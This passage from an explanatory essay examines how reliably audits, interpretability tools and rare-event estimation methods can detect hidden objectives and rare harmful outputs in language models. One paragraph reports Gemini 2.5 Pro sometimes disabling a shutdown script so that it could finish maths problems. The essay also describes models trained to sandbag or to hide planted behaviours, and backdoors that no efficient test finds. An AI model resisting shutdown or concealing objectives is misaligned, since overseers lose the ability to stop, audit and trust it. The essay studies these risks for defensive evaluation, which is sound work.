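The remaining risk also depends on the risk before the search. If half of all models had a hidden objective, a model in which the search that finds 75 per cent of them found nothing would still have a 20 per cent chance of having one.

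False alarms make positive results less reliable too. If the search also flags 20 per cent of the harmless models, it flags 180 of these along with the 75 real cases, so only 29 per cent of its alarms are correct. Auditors can reduce this problem by confirming each finding, for instance by changing the activations or asking the questions that a suspicious feature suggests, but they have no similar way to confirm a clean result.

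The 75 per cent figure is the weak point in the calculation. It happens to match the three teams in four that won the first auditing game, but those teams were all looking for the same objective, so their success doesn't show that one team would find three objectives out of four. Even as an estimate of how often teams succeed, three out of four has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 99 per cent. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate because they had only ten models and one blue team.

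More games would narrow the range for planted objectives, but they wouldn't show how often auditors find objectives that nobody planted. To measure that, researchers would need a collection of models known to have developed hidden objectives on their own, including those that every audit had missed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also uses auditing games to evaluate interpretability tools, says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over from planted behaviours to natural ones.

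Planted objectives may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually throughout training. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training can produce a model that sandbags without any visible reasoning. A model that developed the habit by itself might have to reason about it, and an auditor could then read that reasoning. In AuditBench, the success rate fell from about a half to less than a quarter when researchers changed both how they planted a behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess it. If natural objectives differ as much from planted ones as planted ones do from one another, an audit that finds nothing could correspond to any row of the table from the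 third to the last.

Acting on an audit's results can also make a pass weaker evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose the developers in the example retrain the 75 models in which the search found an objective. In 50 of them the retraining removes the objective, but in the other 25 it only makes the objective harder to detect. All 1,000 models now pass, and 50 of them, or 5 per cent, have a hidden objective, compared with 2.7 per cent of those that passed at first. AuditBench gives a reason to take this risk seriously, because training its models not to confess made them harder to audit, and they still showed the planted behaviours.

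### What to expect from interpretability

Amodei's essay argues for looking inside models because a deceptive model's behaviour can't be trusted as evidence. It states an ambitious goal for Anthropic, that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei compares the eventual tool to a medical scan that doctors repeat before and after treatment, and he would bet strongly on having a reliable version within five to ten years. But he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, far more than Anthropic had found.

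The results from 2026 fall far short of this goal. On the hardest models in AuditBench, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anthropic also couldn't easily tell whether it had reached the goal for problems nobody had planted, because "most model problems" is a detection rate and the total number of such problems is unknown.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), written in a personal capacity, he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will provide them without a breakthrough. He says people notice the flaws of behavioural tests but overlook equally basic flaws in interpretability, such as superposition and the errors of its tools. A search for a deceptive circuit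 may miss it, and nobody knows whether an auditor would need to understand 90 per cent of a model or 99.99 per cent to rule one out.

One reader answered that someone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they describe. The first reader's proposal resembles running an extracted program in place of the network. It assumes that the understood part has no hidden objective made up of pieces that each look harmless.

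Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer among several, because it may fail in different cases from other methods. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Suppose the model in the earlier calculation passes a second search that also finds 75 per cent of objectives. The risk falls from 2.7 to 0.7 per cent if the two searches miss objectives independently, but stays at 2.7 per cent if they miss the same ones, however many searches of the same kind follow. Examining activations can therefore be worth adding even if it is less sensitive than a conversation, as long as it catches some of what conversations miss. AuditBench counted successes for each tool separately, so its overall rates understate the value of a tool that finds few objectives but finds ones that other tools miss.

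His team has changed its research accordingly. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, from late 2025, explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now measures its progress on specific tasks that bear on safety. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations, but it learned much more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, its prediction that classifiers based on features would cope better with unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. The team still values autoencoders for exploration.

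The pragmatic approach also means trying simple methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When a new prompt stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team never needed to examine its activations. This result covers only the prompts the team tried.

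A critic in the discussion of the essay objected that people rarely foresee what a scientific breakthrough will be good for, so research chosen for its usefulness on current models is unlikely to produce one. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the attempt to explain networks piece by piece, which they compare to predicting the weather by following every molecule. They argue that a large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also consider the field's record poor. In one study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern disappeared when researchers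 used a different set of sentences. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The point about unusual cases is a serious objection to any claim that a model has no hidden objective. It is a weaker objection to an audit that finds something, because an auditor can discover a bias about AI regulation without having a short explanation of the whole model. When they conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", they also leave out the first auditing game, which Marks and colleagues had published two months earlier.

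Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 fits that description, so the clearest use of activations in a release assessment supports their approach at least as well as the one they criticise. But like probes, steering worked because the researchers knew what they were looking for. An auditor who doesn't know needs a first clue from conversations, training data or a list of features.

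## Estimating the chance of outputs too rare to sample

An audit can miss a hidden objective without anyone knowing how likely the miss was. When people can specify the output they fear, they can ask the narrower question of how often the model would produce it on a given range of inputs. The obvious method is to run the model many times and count how often the output appears. This works for common failures but shows very little about rare ones.

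### What clean tests show

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which gives the earlier figure of three in a million for the sampled images.

A failure with a probability of one in a billion has only a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in a million tests, but it should happen about ten times if the model then handles ten billion requests. Lowering the upper bound on a failure's probability to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure, and measuring a rate that low to within about 10 per cent would take 100 billion tests. The result would hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

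### Two ways to do better

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating probabilities too small to measure by sampling. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each model reads a text of 21 to 34 tokens and outputs the highest-scoring next token, so all the randomness comes from the text. The texts came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings, random English words and random Spanish words. Each token in a text is drawn independently, which makes the text's probability easy to calculate.

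For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose up to 256 tokens that the model outputs with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They estimated the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion texts per distribution. The methods had a budget of roughly 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would produce each of these tokens less than once on average.

One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a text has three tokens, each of which is "zebra" with probability 1/1,000, and the model gives the unwanted output only when all three are "zebra". The true probability is 10^-9. Now draw texts in which each token is "zebra" half of the time. One text in eight gives the unwanted output, but such texts are 500^3 = 125 million times as common as they should be. Each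 one therefore counts as 8 × 10^-9 of a failure, and the estimate is

1/8 × 8 × 10^-9 = 10^-9

A thousand samples give this answer to within about 8 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need more than 100 billion.

The method depends on knowing which inputs cause the output. Suppose texts with three "walrus" tokens also cause it and are just as rare as the known cause, but nobody has noticed. The true probability is then 2 × 10^-9, but the new distribution has made "walrus" about half as common as before. A thousand samples will almost certainly contain no text with three of them, so the estimate stays at half the true value. If one did appear, it would count as eight failures, and the estimate would jump to 0.008, which is four million times too high. These errors average out over endless repetitions, but nearly every run is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls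 this under-coverage.

Wu and Hilton built the new distribution in two ways. The token-by-token version estimates how much each token at each position raises the target's score and samples the helpful ones more often. It treats positions separately, so it can miss an output that occurs only when, say, the last two tokens match. The random-walk version changes one token at a time and favours texts in which the target scores highly, so it can find such combinations.

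The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations on ordinary texts instead of searching for examples. Wu and Hilton recorded the list of activations just before the final step of each run. They split each list into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. They treated the parts as independent and combined the first part from every run with the second part from every run, which turned 65,536 real lists into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

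For example, suppose the target wins only if both parts are unusually high, and each is high in one run out of 10,000. The real runs would include six or seven cases of each and probably no case of both. The artificial lists would include about 43 cases of both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent. But even uncorrelated parts can be high together more often than independent parts would be, which makes the estimate too low, or less often, which makes it too high.

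The table gives the average loss, a measure of error that is zero for a perfect estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The constant guess is a proxy for ordinary sampling.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's shortfall in score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
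| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average, but the random walk did better on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Recombining activations improved with more runs but levelled off at a higher loss than importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption limited its accuracy. None of the methods was precise. For a single estimate, a loss of 1.48 means being about four times too low or 11 times too high.

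These figures also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often found no example of the rarest outputs and returned zero, while recombining activations tended to overestimate probabilities, especially those of the rarest outputs.

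Parulekar and Liu added a method that breaks a rare event into stages. If one activation list in ten brings the target within some distance of being the model's output, one in ten of those brings it closer still, and so on for nine stages, the overall probability is 10^-9. A thousand samples per stage are enough to estimate each factor. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, this method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal to recombining activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate. The staged method relies on a fitted distribution of activations that treats each coordinate as independent, and its worst underestimates came from errors in that fit.

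Despite the ranking, Wu and Hilton want to develop methods that don't search for examples. They consider a network that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a particular output, so importance sampling would return zero. But anyone who knows that the function behaves like a random one can estimate the probability of that output as 2^-256 without finding an example.

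### Estimates that assume independence

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make such estimates in general and calls the reasoning behind them heuristic arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the rule that two quantities count as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. New arguments can therefore change an estimate, though they cannot overturn a valid proof.

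The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find a catastrophe, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

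From the same three numbers, one can prove only that the probability is no higher than 10^-6, because the conditions might always hold together. The proofs about the Max-of-K networks had a similar problem, because they had to allow for small errors all reinforcing one another. A heuristic estimate does not assume the worst about what is unexplained. If someone later discovers that the third condition always holds when the first does, the estimate rises to 10^-12.

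Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about unproved statements. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions an argument of this kind by Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam for Fermat's last theorem, which states that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers. A simple version for fourth powers starts from the fact that there are m pairs of positive whole numbers in which the larger is m. Fourth powers of this size are at least 4m³ apart, so if the sums fall at random, each sum has at most a 1/(4m³) chance of being a fourth power, and the expected number of solutions for each m is at most 1/(4m²). If a search up to m = 1,000,000 finds no solutions, the expected number beyond that is below one in four million.

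For cubes, the same reasoning gives an expected number of solutions proportional to 1/m. The sum over all m grows without limit, so the argument predicts infinitely many solutions. There are none, because cubes have structure that the argument leaves out.

A trained network could also have such structure, and a heuristic estimate could miss it. If a model has learned to satisfy all three conditions whenever it sees a certain phrase, the estimate of 10^-18 could be wrong by a factor of a trillion. Christiano and colleagues also leave open whether any formal rule can accept the valid heuristic arguments and reject the spurious ones. One reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an outline of the centre's plans, objected that no results yet justify making heuristic explanations the foundation for everything else.

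The centre replies that its estimates, though not proofs, should have to meet a measurable standard. *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, which is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. The explanation must be no larger than the network, up to a constant factor. The algorithm must also answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

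Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If the true probability is 10^-9, a million samples give an expected squared error of 10^-15, while always answering zero gives a squared error of only 10^-18. The centre expects an algorithm that matches sampling on every network to do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but this is a further hope that the principle does not imply.

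These explanations would also differ from those in the rest of the field because they are meant for an algorithm to use, not for people to read. They could therefore be as large and incomprehensible as the network. In a talk on *Low probability estimation*, Hilton suggested that the matching sampling principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Under this definition, an explanation would be good if it improved estimates, even if no one could say what the parts of the network do.

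### Results for untrained networks

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported algorithms that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It also reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained.

The most complete result so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026), which studies networks made of ordinary layers with random weights. (Gabriel Wu, who wrote the 2024 paper with Hilton, is a different person.) The method calculates how the activations are distributed across all inputs without running any input through the network. For each layer, it tracks the average and variance of each unit, how the units vary together, and finer departures from a bell curve. It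 then uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. For example, if a unit's value before the ReLU follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average value after the ReLU is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, the advantage grows in proportion to the width of the network. The proof covers a class of smooth activation functions that excludes the ReLUs used in the experiments.

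They also tested the method on rare events, defined as a unit's total exceeding a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, its typical error was below 30 per cent for probabilities around one in 570,000. With the same computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695.

These networks are untrained, so they have none of the behaviours that an auditor would look for. Training gives the weights structure that the method assumes is absent. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They think extending the method to trained networks will probably require a record of the training process, from which an algorithm could build up an explanation as the network learns. If so, an outside auditor who has only the finished weights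 could not use the method.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's longer-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during this training, because training could also lower the estimate by finding cases that the estimator gets wrong.

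### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

One method that already works on production models does not use their internals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the answers they saw were harmless. They called this the query's elicitation probability, and used the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among many more queries of the same kind.

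The forecast relies on these extremes following a regular trend. Suppose the riskiest 1 per cent of queries in a test each have a probability of at least 10^-8, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent at least 10^-4. The exponent halves as the queries become ten times rarer. If that continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^-2, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10^-1. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test and justify it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples.

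They tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000.

| | Extrapolating the extremes | Fitting a curve to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
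| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Forecasts made by extrapolating the extremes were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86 per cent when the researchers increased the number of queries from 900 to 90,000.

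Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, because a single run of the model is enough to calculate it. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether any query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

Small probabilities also add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 per cent, even though no single query looks dangerous.

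Sampling enough answers to measure each probability takes a lot of compute, and several papers from 2026 try to reduce the amount needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweights the answers as in the zebra example. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model but devotes more of its samples to half-finished answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. These methods estimate the risk of a single prompt, so they could supply the measurements for a forecast.

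Jones and colleagues assume that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and that a small test may not reach the extreme part of the range. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, but a deployed model may receive billions. They think the trend would continue that far but had no practical way to check.

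This kind of extrapolation would fail if a model misbehaved only when it saw a secret phrase, because ordinary queries may give no sign of increasing risk. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of misbehaviour over a range of inputs so broad that every possible text has some chance of occurring. But a ten-token phrase, with tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, has a probability of about 10^-47 at any given place in the text. The rarest outputs in their experiments were about 10^38 times more common. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody who controls a network's training can plant some behaviours that no efficient test will find.
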